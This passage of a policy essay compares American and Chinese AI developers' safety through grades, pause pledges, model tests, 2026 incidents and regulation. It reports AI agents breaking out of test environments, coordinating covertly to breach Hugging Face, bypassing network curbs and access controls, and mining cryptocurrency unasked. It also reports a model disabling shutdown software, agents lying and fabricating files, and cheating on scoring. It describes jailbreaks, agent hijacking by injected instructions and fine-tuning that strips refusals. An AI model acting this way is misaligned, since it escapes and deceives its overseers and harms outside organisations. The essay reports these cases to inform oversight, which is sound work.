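| Current harms | 1.5 | 1.4 |

The two countries score nearly the same on current harms, the domain the institute designed to capture outcomes instead of commitments and processes. In the domains that depend most on documents, the gap is well over a full grade. We would expect this pattern if much of the American lead came from publishing more, but it isn't proof. The American average for current harms is low because xAI got an F and Meta a D-, while the three leaders average about 2.2. Benchmarks of today's models may also reveal little about how a company would handle a much more dangerous one.

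The leaders also earned their grades in risk assessment partly by testing versions of their models altered to stop refusing requests, which shows what the models can do, and by working with outside testers and paying people to report flaws. The reviewers found little or no such work to assess at the Chinese companies. Even so, none of the nine companies ran a controlled trial on its flagship model to measure how much it helps people do harm. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company.

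The design of some indicators favours Western companies. Three of the ten information-sharing indicators give credit for taking part in schemes that grew out of a G7 process, the European Union and the Seoul summit. Another gives credit for answering the institute's own survey, which Z.ai was the only Chinese company to do. Six of the seven reviewers work at Western institutions, and the seventh, Yi Zeng, works at Renmin University in Beijing. The institute tried to compensate by giving reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation, and several winter reviewers praised practices that Chinese law requires. In the summer, however, the institute wrote that the Chinese companies' ratings mostly reflect their regulatory environment and not their own leadership on safety.

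Mistral raised a different objection in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. It releases open-weight models, leaves customers to add the controls they need, and says the index penalises companies for working this way. Such a penalty would also lower the grades of Chinese developers, many of which release open weights. But customers who want to do harm will not add controls, so reviewers can reasonably mark a company down for leaving them out. Axios also notes that several reviewers are known for worrying about advanced AI. Their outlook could explain why all the grades are low, but is less likely to explain why American companies did better than Chinese ones.

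### What Chinese developers have promised and published

In its paper on 2028, Anthropic reports that as of 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and was arguing for tighter controls on them, so the figure is a claim by an interested party. A comparison would also require the same figure for American developers. Anthropic does not name the 13 laboratories when it makes the claim, and a list that long may include some well below the frontier, just as a list of 13 American developers would include many smaller than Anthropic and OpenAI.

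Later evidence still fits the direction of the claim. In June 2026, the institute's reviewers gave Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek an F for risk assessment, and none of the three had published a framework. The reviewers did praise Alibaba Cloud for disclosing more than its Chinese peers about its model's tendency to act against its users' intentions. The three are also a small sample, since *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on the national security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers with highly capable models.

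In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). They pledged to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards, including with simulated attacks. An updated version in July 2025 also covered the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five new companies signed it. According to AI Frontiers, DeepSeek did not sign the update.

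People disagree about what these commitments mean. Singer (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, saw a "surprising consensus" between leading developers in the two countries. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) reads them as a Party-led initiative that puts political security first. On that reading, a company that tested only what its model says about the Communist Party, and not whether it can help someone make a pathogen, could still keep its promise to assess the model. The wording allows either reading, and only published test results could settle which is right.

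In July 2025, the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory published a safety framework with the social enterprise Concordia AI, and it also released the results of its own tests for frontier risks. The framework covers hacking, biological threats and loss of control. It sets "yellow lines" that call for extra safeguards and "red lines" that can stop a model's development or release. It is a template for other developers and does not bind any company. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability, but Zhang and colleagues say it did not disclose the results. DeepSeek may therefore be more careful than its F grade suggests, but outsiders cannot check whether the tests were serious or how the company responded to the results.

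More recent news suggests that Chinese developers are taking more care. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported in autumn 2026 that Z.ai had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, that ByteDance had a new safety department, and that Moonshot's Kimi model now had curbs on cyber offence. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, Chinese researchers published a couple of AI safety papers a month in 2023 and 50 or 60 a month by mid-2026. Those papers come from the whole field, so they show that China has people who could do safety work, but they reveal much less about whether its companies listen to them.

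Even observers who worry about both the United States and China tend to see American companies as ahead on safety. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the steps American companies have taken "commendable but insufficient" and urges Chinese companies to take them too.

### What happened to the pause pledges

A promise to pause is the most costly part of a safety framework, because a company that keeps it may lose customers and investors to competitors that carry on. It is also the best evidence that a developer would put safety ahead of speed. The Future of Life Institute found that by the summer of 2026, all four of the highest-scoring American companies had weakened or dropped such promises.

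Anthropic's change drew the most attention. The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had partly explained its reasoning in the previous version, quoted by Stelling and colleagues, where it wrote that if competitors lacked equivalent safeguards, the extra risk from its own models would be small, and it might then lower the safeguards it required of itself. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic for explaining the February change at length in public, which they say xAI and Google DeepMind had not done when they revised their frameworks.

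The other three companies can also cite competitors when lowering their own safety standards. OpenAI's updated framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to what other developers do. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company justify releasing a model by arguing that it adds little risk compared with competitors' models. Meta's strictest rules apply only if its model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible, so they might not apply if a competitor's model could do the same.

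xAI never had as much to give up, but its revisions show what can happen when a rule meets a finished product. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific danger thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests, and in August it published a final framework without them. The August version also replaced a commitment to outside testing of safeguards with a statement that xAI "may" give outsiders access to certain information.

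A serious argument for what Anthropic did is that if the most careful company stops alone, a less careful one may take its place at the frontier, and the world may be worse off. This is the better-us-than-them argument applied to companies instead of countries. It also undermines the case for racing that depends on careful developers. If American companies abandon good practices under competition, a policy that increases competition will remove what was supposed to keep h low. The frameworks allow for less caution during a race, so they are not a reason to trust American developers in one.

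Even after this retreat, the four American companies still run more tests and publish more than any Chinese company in the index, and the Chinese companies had made no comparable promises to pause. Companies' actions matter as well as their written pledges, and OpenAI did pause some of its training in the summer of 2026 after its agents attacked another company. Anthropic and OpenAI have also both endorsed the option of a pause, provided that well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stop together on terms that everyone can verify.

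### Which company would be first?

The formula requires comparing the American company that would be first if America won with the Chinese company that would be first if China did. A national average weights every company equally, as if each were equally likely to be first, which is almost certainly wrong. Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a 30 per cent chance of being first among the American companies, and Meta and xAI have 5 per cent each. The expected summer score of the American winner is then 2.18, above the plain average of 1.78. If xAI has a 50 per cent chance and the other four share the rest equally, the expected score falls to 1.36. If xAI were certain to be first, the score would be 0.65, below the Chinese average.

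The first of these cases is currently closer to the truth. The models that worried governments most in the first half of 2026 came from Anthropic and OpenAI, the two highest scorers, while DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable when the institute chose its companies in April. That supports the belief that an American winner would be more careful than a Chinese one. It also means that the highest-scoring companies are building the most dangerous models. The index does not adjust for this, so a company with a C+ and a very powerful model could easily pose more risk today than one with an F and a weaker model.

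No one can convert the grades into probabilities either. In the earlier example where only catastrophe matters and racing adds 3 percentage points of risk, the rival had to be 20 points more dangerous. A gap of one or two grades might correspond to 20 points, or to half a point. The existential safety grades are the most relevant to a catastrophe, and the best companies got a D+ on them. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing the risk "sensible but entirely inadequate". If even the best plan would probably fail, h and f could be close together, even if one side writes much better safety reports.

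Racing could also change which company wins within a country. Safety tests take time, so a race gives some advantage to the company that runs the fewest. A government that drops testing requirements for all its developers helps xAI as much as it helps Anthropic.

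## Comparing model tests and incident records

American models do much better than Chinese ones on tests of whether a model will help someone who wants to cause harm. But the most serious known cases of AI systems escaping their developers' control all involve American companies.

### Will the model help someone do harm?

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines in a test. The best-known comparison comes from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. On 30 September 2025 it published results for three DeepSeek models and four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. In one test, CAISI used a common jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to ignore its training to refuse. DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most secure of the three Chinese models, responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious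 requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

CAISI also tested whether attackers could hijack AI agents by slipping them malicious instructions. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents running on American models. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* adds that DeepSeek's R1 tried to hand over two-factor login codes in 37 per cent of tests, compared with 4 per cent for the American models.

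A gap of 94 to 8 is too wide to blame on small design flaws, but its exact size is less certain. CAISI's announcement does not give the number of requests. The sponsor also had a preferred outcome. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as showing that "American AI dominates".

CAISI may also have tested the models under different conditions. TechRepublic reports that CAISI ran them from their weights, the parameters a model learns in training, rather than through the developers' online services. That can't be true of GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose developers keep the weights private. If CAISI reached those two through services with their own filters, it was partly comparing models that had added filters with models that didn't. But anyone can download gpt-oss, and TechRepublic puts the American models'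 compliance with jailbreak requests at 5 to 12 per cent. If gpt-oss took that test, an open-weight model can resist jailbreaks about as well as a closed one.

All seven models are now old, but DeepSeek's weakness lasted into 2026. *Security Stress Test* (2026), published in May by the research organisation FAR.AI, found that low-skill attackers got past the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards in 98 to 100 per cent of attempts in every area tested, including cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. A jailbreak that was already public for the previous model worked unchanged on the new one, which is more damning than the percentages because DeepSeek could have looked up the flaw and fixed it before release.

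The other important test assessed Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, the researchers submitted their assessment on 3 April 2026 and compared K2.5 with GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. They came from Constellation, the Anthropic Fellows Program, Brown University, Imperial College London and five other institutions. A machine-written summary, *Automated draft from LLL*, reports that K2.5 was about as capable as the two American models but refused fewer requests about dangerous materials. The summary also describes it as more sycophantic, more prone to misaligned behaviour and more likely to cooperate with people trying to misuse it. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, so its fellows' programme is not a neutral sponsor, but most of the other named institutions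 have no such stake.

### After the download

The same summary describes a second experiment on K2.5, which matters more than the comparison. One tester modified the model using less than $500 of computing and about ten hours of work. Its refusals on a set of test requests fell from 100 per cent to 5 per cent, and it kept its core abilities. The official version's perfect score therefore gave no protection against someone willing to make the same change.

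A company that keeps a model's weights private can respond when its safeguards fail by adding filters, watching for suspicious use, closing accounts or withdrawing the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't take these steps for their copies. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes a warning that open models with growing hacking abilities create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

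This weakness comes from releasing a model's weights openly, not from the developer's nationality, so it also applies to OpenAI's gpt-oss. But Chinese companies release more of their best models this way, so in practice it affects the comparison between countries.

Open release also has a safety benefit. Li Xiaojian, who runs the Beijing testing company Fangcun AI, points out in Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* that outside researchers can examine an open model much more thoroughly than a closed one. That helps explain why so many people have found faults in Chinese models. Some Chinese developers are also starting to address the risks of open-weight models. In November 2026, Tse, Galeev and colleagues at Z.ai and Concordia AI published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

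### Compliance and capability

A model that agrees to every malicious request is not very dangerous if it cannot do much. Suppose a weak model agrees to 94 of 100 malicious requests and succeeds at 5 per cent of those 94, while a strong model agrees to 8 and succeeds at half. With these invented success rates, the weak model would cause harm 4.7 times on average and the strong one 4 times, despite their very different refusal rates. The harm from the strong model's successes might also be much more serious.

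Tests of Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, show why capability matters. The British and American government institutes tested it together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the most capable American models completed 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best American models. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack.

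These figures measure capability rather than refusals, because UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards for the tests. The public versions keep those safeguards on. So the most dangerous hacking models were American but had working safeguards, while K3 was weaker and its safeguards did not work. Moonshot then gave up what control it had over K3 by releasing the model's weights on 27 July, four days after the assessment, according to Forkast.

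The Decoder suggests that K3 may have scored poorly on hacking tests because it was trained on the outputs of an Anthropic model. A US official accuses Moonshot of distilling such a model to improve K3. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for offensive hacking, so those outputs would contain few examples of it. If this unconfirmed explanation is right, American safeguards have also been limiting what a Chinese model can do.

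### Will the model stay under control?

The jailbreak tests reveal very little about loss of control, because refusing a criminal and staying within a developer's limits are different abilities. A model that refuses every request for help making a weapon could still disable the software that monitors it, and a model that obeys anyone who asks might never do anything unasked.

In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which assessed recent Chinese and American models in seven areas: hacking, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion. No model crossed a red line in the laboratory's safety framework, and none crossed even a yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Most models also stayed below the yellow lines for deception and self-replication, but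 some reasoning models did not.

The laboratory drew these lines itself, so a reader who would draw them lower might be less reassured. The results are also more than a year old, and models have become much better since, especially at hacking. The February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* uses more complex hacking scenarios and studies how agents can go wrong as they expand their own memory and tools. But it covers only five of the original areas, leaving out collusion and biological and chemical risks.

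The most recent Chinese test is Fangcun's, from October 2026. Fangcun ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash over the public interface and took no money from DeepSeek, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. When warned of a coming shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests, but in 2 per cent when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. The model was safer than earlier DeepSeek V4 systems, and Li says the problems are not specific to DeepSeek. The model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it might behave worse in ordinary use.

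Direct comparisons suggest that Li is right. *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*, a Reuters report published in The Straits Times in October 2026, describes several. In one experiment, researchers at Chinese universities and a Chinese security company had agents bid for simulated contracts. Agents made at least one false claim in 88 per cent of sessions with Alibaba's model, the same share with Moonshot's and 84 per cent with DeepSeek's. When the agents could learn from earlier rounds, the three models' deception rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. American models gave similar results. In another study, 11 agents running on Chinese and American models faced missing files and broken tools. Agents from both countries guessed at answers or fabricated files instead of admitting failure.

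### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises to measure their abilities. It had disabled the safeguards it uses in its commercial products because it expected an isolated test environment to contain the agents.

Two staff members of the research organisation METR and a contractor for the nonprofit Redwood Research investigated an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents and published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 took part in the attack, according to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*.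 The agents gained wide access to Hugging Face's systems and downloaded private code. Nobody had asked them to attack anyone outside the test. Many thought their exercises were impossible and were looking for ways to cheat the automated scoring.

Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an OpenAI team noticed by 26 May that the company's models had reached the internet. In early July OpenAI rebuilt the system the agents were exploiting, but the agents soon found another way to communicate. The company later admitted that it could have responded sooner to early signals.

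Anthropic and Meta then made similar admissions, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. In July, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's statement that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* describes the Anthropic and Meta cases as smaller. Australia announced in September that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal.

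The UK AI Security Institute has also measured this behaviour in a simulation. It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, now OpenAI's flagship, with the company's hacking filters switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). Two models from one company are too few to establish a trend.

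### What the developers did next

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

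In September, an agent in another OpenAI training run got around network restrictions. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Reuters reported that decision in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

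OpenAI's decision to stop is better evidence of restraint than any safety framework, because the company gave up time and probably revenue without waiting for its competitors to agree to stop too. It is a counterexample to the claim that an American company would never slow down during a race.

But the restraint came late. OpenAI's team had noticed the problem in May, and the company announced its first training pause only after the agents had attacked another company. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, between the two pauses. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is more encouraging, because OpenAI acted on its own test results before the public had the model.

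### Why so few Chinese incidents are known

Reuters examined more than 200 documents and interviewed a dozen experts and people familiar with the Chinese industry. It found no evidence that a Chinese agent had independently escaped to the wider internet or evaded shutdown. Chinese developers have reported two smaller cases of agents overstepping their limits.

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes an incident involving ROME, an agent from an Alibaba-linked team. Early one morning, a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the team's training servers. The developers first suspected an outside attacker or a badly configured network. After comparing the alerts with their training records, they found that the agent had connected to an outside computer without permission and had used company processors to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had told it to do either, and the violations recurred across several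 training runs. The developers then created training examples that teach agents to avoid unsafe actions, and conceded that current models are "markedly underdeveloped in safety, security, and controllability".

In *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), DeepSeek reports that agents in its training system searched for leftover answers and tried to forge user requests. After the company added access controls, one agent tried to get around them and forced part of the storage system to shut down. Other agents crashed systems by accident. DeepSeek writes that its tighter controls address only part of the problem. OpenAI's agents also began by trying to cheat on their tasks, but no evidence has emerged that either Chinese case led to a break-in at another organisation.

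Chinese models may simply be less capable. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, told reporters that Chinese developers might need to advance further before they encountered cases like OpenAI's. A diplomat told Reuters that Chinese regulators privately put Kimi K3 three to six months behind the leading American models. If Chinese agents have stayed contained because they are worse at hacking, that protection will disappear as the models improve.

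Chinese developers may also run fewer of the tests in which these accidents happen. OpenAI's agents escaped during a hacking evaluation with safeguards off. A company that never runs such a test cannot have that accident, but it also won't find out what its model can do. Singer, Elmgren and Guest found in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025) that China's counterpart to the British and American institutes did not appear to be set up to test frontier models itself.

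Chinese developers may have had incidents that never became public. Singer told Reuters that nobody knows whether China has had an incident like OpenAI's. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety results for only 31, or 3.6 per cent, according to The Indian Express article *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable American figure, and the companies could have tested in private. But companies that rarely publish test results may be even less willing to disclose accidents.

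American disclosure is limited too. Reporting such incidents is voluntary, according to Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman. OpenAI set the terms of METR's investigation and restricted it to the week of the attack, although the agents had been misbehaving for two months.

The effects of these explanations multiply together. Suppose Chinese agents misbehave as often as American ones, but Chinese companies run a quarter as many risky tests, notice half as large a share of the incidents and publish a quarter as large a share of those they notice. The public would then hear of one Chinese incident for every 32 American ones. These fractions are invented, but even moderate differences could hide an equally bad record. Better containment in China would also produce few incidents, and nobody outside the companies can currently tell which explanation is right.

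### What the evidence says about the safety premise

The misuse tests support the claim that American developers are more careful. Several teams found weak safeguards in Chinese models over at least ten months, and DeepSeek left a publicly known flaw unfixed. But this is a weaker argument for racing than it seems, because much of the danger does not depend on who is first. Even if American developers build the most powerful model, Chinese companies can release the weights of a slightly weaker one a few months later.

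Suppose open-weight Chinese models add 3 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe whichever country wins. Both h and f then rise by 3 points, so the difference between them stays the same. In the earlier example where only catastrophe matters, the break-even added risk is still 0.75 points. An American lead would help only if defenders used the months before the Chinese release to fix the weaknesses the new model could exploit.

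The evidence on loss of control gives little reason to set f above h. Chinese and American models deceive and cheat in similar ways when researchers test them side by side. American companies have had the worst known accidents, but they also build the most capable agents and publish more about what goes wrong. The 2026 incidents therefore don't show that Chinese developers are safer, just as CAISI's jailbreak results don't prove that American developers could control a superintelligence.

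The pauses are the strongest evidence in favour of American developers, because a leading company stopped when its own systems became hard to control. They justify some extra confidence in OpenAI, but less in American developers as a group. No Chinese company is known to have faced the same choice, so the pauses do not show that a Chinese developer would have carried on.

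## Comparing governments' control of developers and use of AI power

A government can reduce danger by making its developers more careful, but it can also use the AI they build in dangerous ways.

### China's rules for developers

On paper, China controls its developers more tightly than the United States does. Zhang and colleagues explain that since August 2023, a company offering the public a generative AI service that can influence opinion has had to register its model and pass a security assessment before release. The company must show that the model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, respects people's rights and is reasonably transparent and reliable.

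A technical standard from April 2025 sets out how to test for this and covers 31 risks, from content safety and discrimination to commercial fairness and reliability. A draft from February 2024 had also told developers to watch for models that might copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons. The final categories centre on other harms, so a model that could help a terrorist make a pathogen could apparently still pass.

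Companies also need the assessment only when they want to release a model to the public. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, a stage at which a Chinese company might not yet have had to register anything.

Another set of binding rules concerns consumers. China's rules on human-like AI interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that month that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents, so the companies evidently expected regulators to enforce the rules. But rules on how chatbots imitate people do little to stop an agent from hacking.

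Known enforcement has also concerned content. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, punished apps including Jianying and Jimeng AI for breaking labelling rules. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led safety benchmark meant to address problems such as data leaks and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

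Chinese officials discuss catastrophic risk in their plans. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Two months later, President Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should build systems to monitor AI, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies. Official guidelines define four severity levels for AI incidents and recommend that companies automatically monitor their models' inputs and outputs.

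The national AI Safety Governance Framework goes further and names both weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. A new version in September 2026 added AI agents and open-source models, according to Mills. But Zhang and colleagues describe the framework as non-binding guidance and conclude that China's current measures mainly target content and security harms. They propose making registration, which China already requires, conditional on tests for dangerous capabilities.

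Chinese regulators can also act quickly without a new AI law. In early 2026, many Chinese technology companies and local governments adopted OpenClaw, an open-source agent. A national security team warned that it could misunderstand instructions and delete emails or important production data, and regulators soon restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies. This was a modest restriction on a much less dangerous system than OpenAI's, but it shows that the Chinese government will limit a popular AI product when it sees a risk to itself.

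### Keeping dangerous models at home

On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Colville explains in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that the draft would ban the export of AI that is very good at generating malicious code, escaping the isolated environments where developers test it, or replicating itself. Companies would need a licence to export the most advanced models, including any with at least two trillion parameters. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson said one aim was to ensure "that AI remains under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*.

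These are the dangerous abilities that China's registration tests mostly leave out. But the draft regulates exports, so a company could still build a self-replicating model and run it in China. An accident there could spread abroad even if no one exported the model.

The controls could reduce the danger from open-weight models if officials used them to keep the most capable ones off the internet. It seems uncertain whether they will, since the draft exempts technology already in the public domain and offers automatic licences for open-source exports. Colville asks whether this will amount to more than extra paperwork. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that companies must already register exports of all the listed technologies while the ministries consider the draft. Chinese officials will therefore at least learn which models are leaving the country.

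### Federal promises and state laws in America

The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law as of 2 December 2026, when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on efforts to write one. CAISI tests models for dangerous abilities, including hacking, but no general federal law requires developers to submit their models before release. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models but includes some national security measures, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

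On 29 September 2026, after the summer's hacking incidents, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they stay within their limits, with attention to hacking and to biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team to check that those controls work and get problems fixed.
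3. An external auditor or evaluator to check them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board to oversee the whole system.

These commitments cover catastrophic risk, and the first was aimed at the kind of behaviour OpenAI's agents showed in July. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). The accord names no common auditor and no standard way of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so a company could hire a lenient auditor and still meet its commitments. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign.

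The companies have since accepted some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after a White House meeting on 3 December, the administration said they would form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and adopt minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by that January date. The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has broken its promise, but add no penalty for breaking it.

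Trump has also created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Such senior officials could put heavy pressure on a company, but without a federal statute they have no general safety standard to enforce.

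The binding American rules on catastrophic risk come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover the risks that models will help with weapons of mass destruction, hack, or evade their developers' control. Developers must report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Much of its text is nearly identical to SB 53's, and it gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents.

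These laws make a company's published promises legally binding, but the company still writes them. A developer that wants to drop a commitment to pause can revise its framework first, as several did before and after SB 53 took effect. The penalties, up to $1 million in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York, are also small for companies that spend billions of dollars on computing. California's law has been in force for less than a year, too short a time to show how strictly the state will enforce it.

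| Measure | Does it bind developers? | Does it reach catastrophic risk? | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: registration and testing | Yes, for services offered to the public | Mostly no | Developers must pass before release |
| China: labelling rules | Yes | No | Regulator has punished apps |
| China: human-like services | Yes | No | In force since July 2026; companies withdrew some agents |
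| China: governance framework and incident guidelines | No | Yes, in part | None |
| China: export controls | Registration binds now; the controls are a draft | Yes, but only for exports | Too new to judge |
| US: federal testing | No | Yes | None |
| US: White House accord | No | Yes | None |
| California: SB 53 | Yes | Yes | Too new to judge |
| New York: RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | Yes | Not yet in force |

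China controls developers more strongly than America does, though America's controls are better targeted. Neither country requires developers to prove, before using their most powerful models, that those models are safe from catastrophic misuse or loss of control. The federal government therefore deserves little credit for American companies' better safety record on paper, and the companies could abandon many of their safety practices without breaking federal law.

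### Washington against the states

The federal government has also tried to weaken the state rules. In December 2025, Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and he made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband funding. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that no president can abolish a state law by decree. Zhang and colleagues likewise say overriding the state laws would generally take an act of Congress.

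Legal pressure can lead a state to weaken its AI law before a court rules. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a weaker law that mostly requires companies to give notice. The privacy group EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado's law was about consumer protection, but a state regulating catastrophic risk could face the same pressure.

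A bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. California and New York already regulate two of these areas. A Democratic majority takes over the House of Representatives in January 2027, and one of the bill's sponsors has proposed amending it to preserve stricter state laws. The elected system that allowed the federal government to attack state safety rules may therefore also lead it to protect them.

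### The case for democracies

That ability to change course is also the best reason to prefer that a democracy hold powerful AI. Unlike Chinese citizens, Americans can vote out a government that abuses its power. American courts can rule against the police, as the Supreme Court did unanimously in *Riley v. California*, which protected mobile phones from searches without a warrant. Reporters can expose what officials want to hide, and politicians can openly oppose official policy. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Neither bill has passed, but both men can keep campaigning for them.

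China has already used AI for repression. In 2019, Human Rights Watch analysed an app that police in Xinjiang used with a system for monitoring the region's Uyghurs and other Muslims. The system gathered personal data and flagged people for investigation over lawful behaviour, such as using too much electricity or avoiding their front doors. In 2022, the United Nations human rights office concluded that China's detention of Uyghurs and others in the region might amount to crimes against humanity.

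In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei explains how more powerful AI could make such a state almost impossible to overthrow. He is most worried about these four tools:

- Fully autonomous weapons, including swarms of armed drones that could follow every citizen.
- Surveillance that reads a whole country's communications and finds dissent before it spreads.
- Personalised propaganda from AI agents that have known their users for years.
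- Strategic advice that helps a ruler use the other three well.

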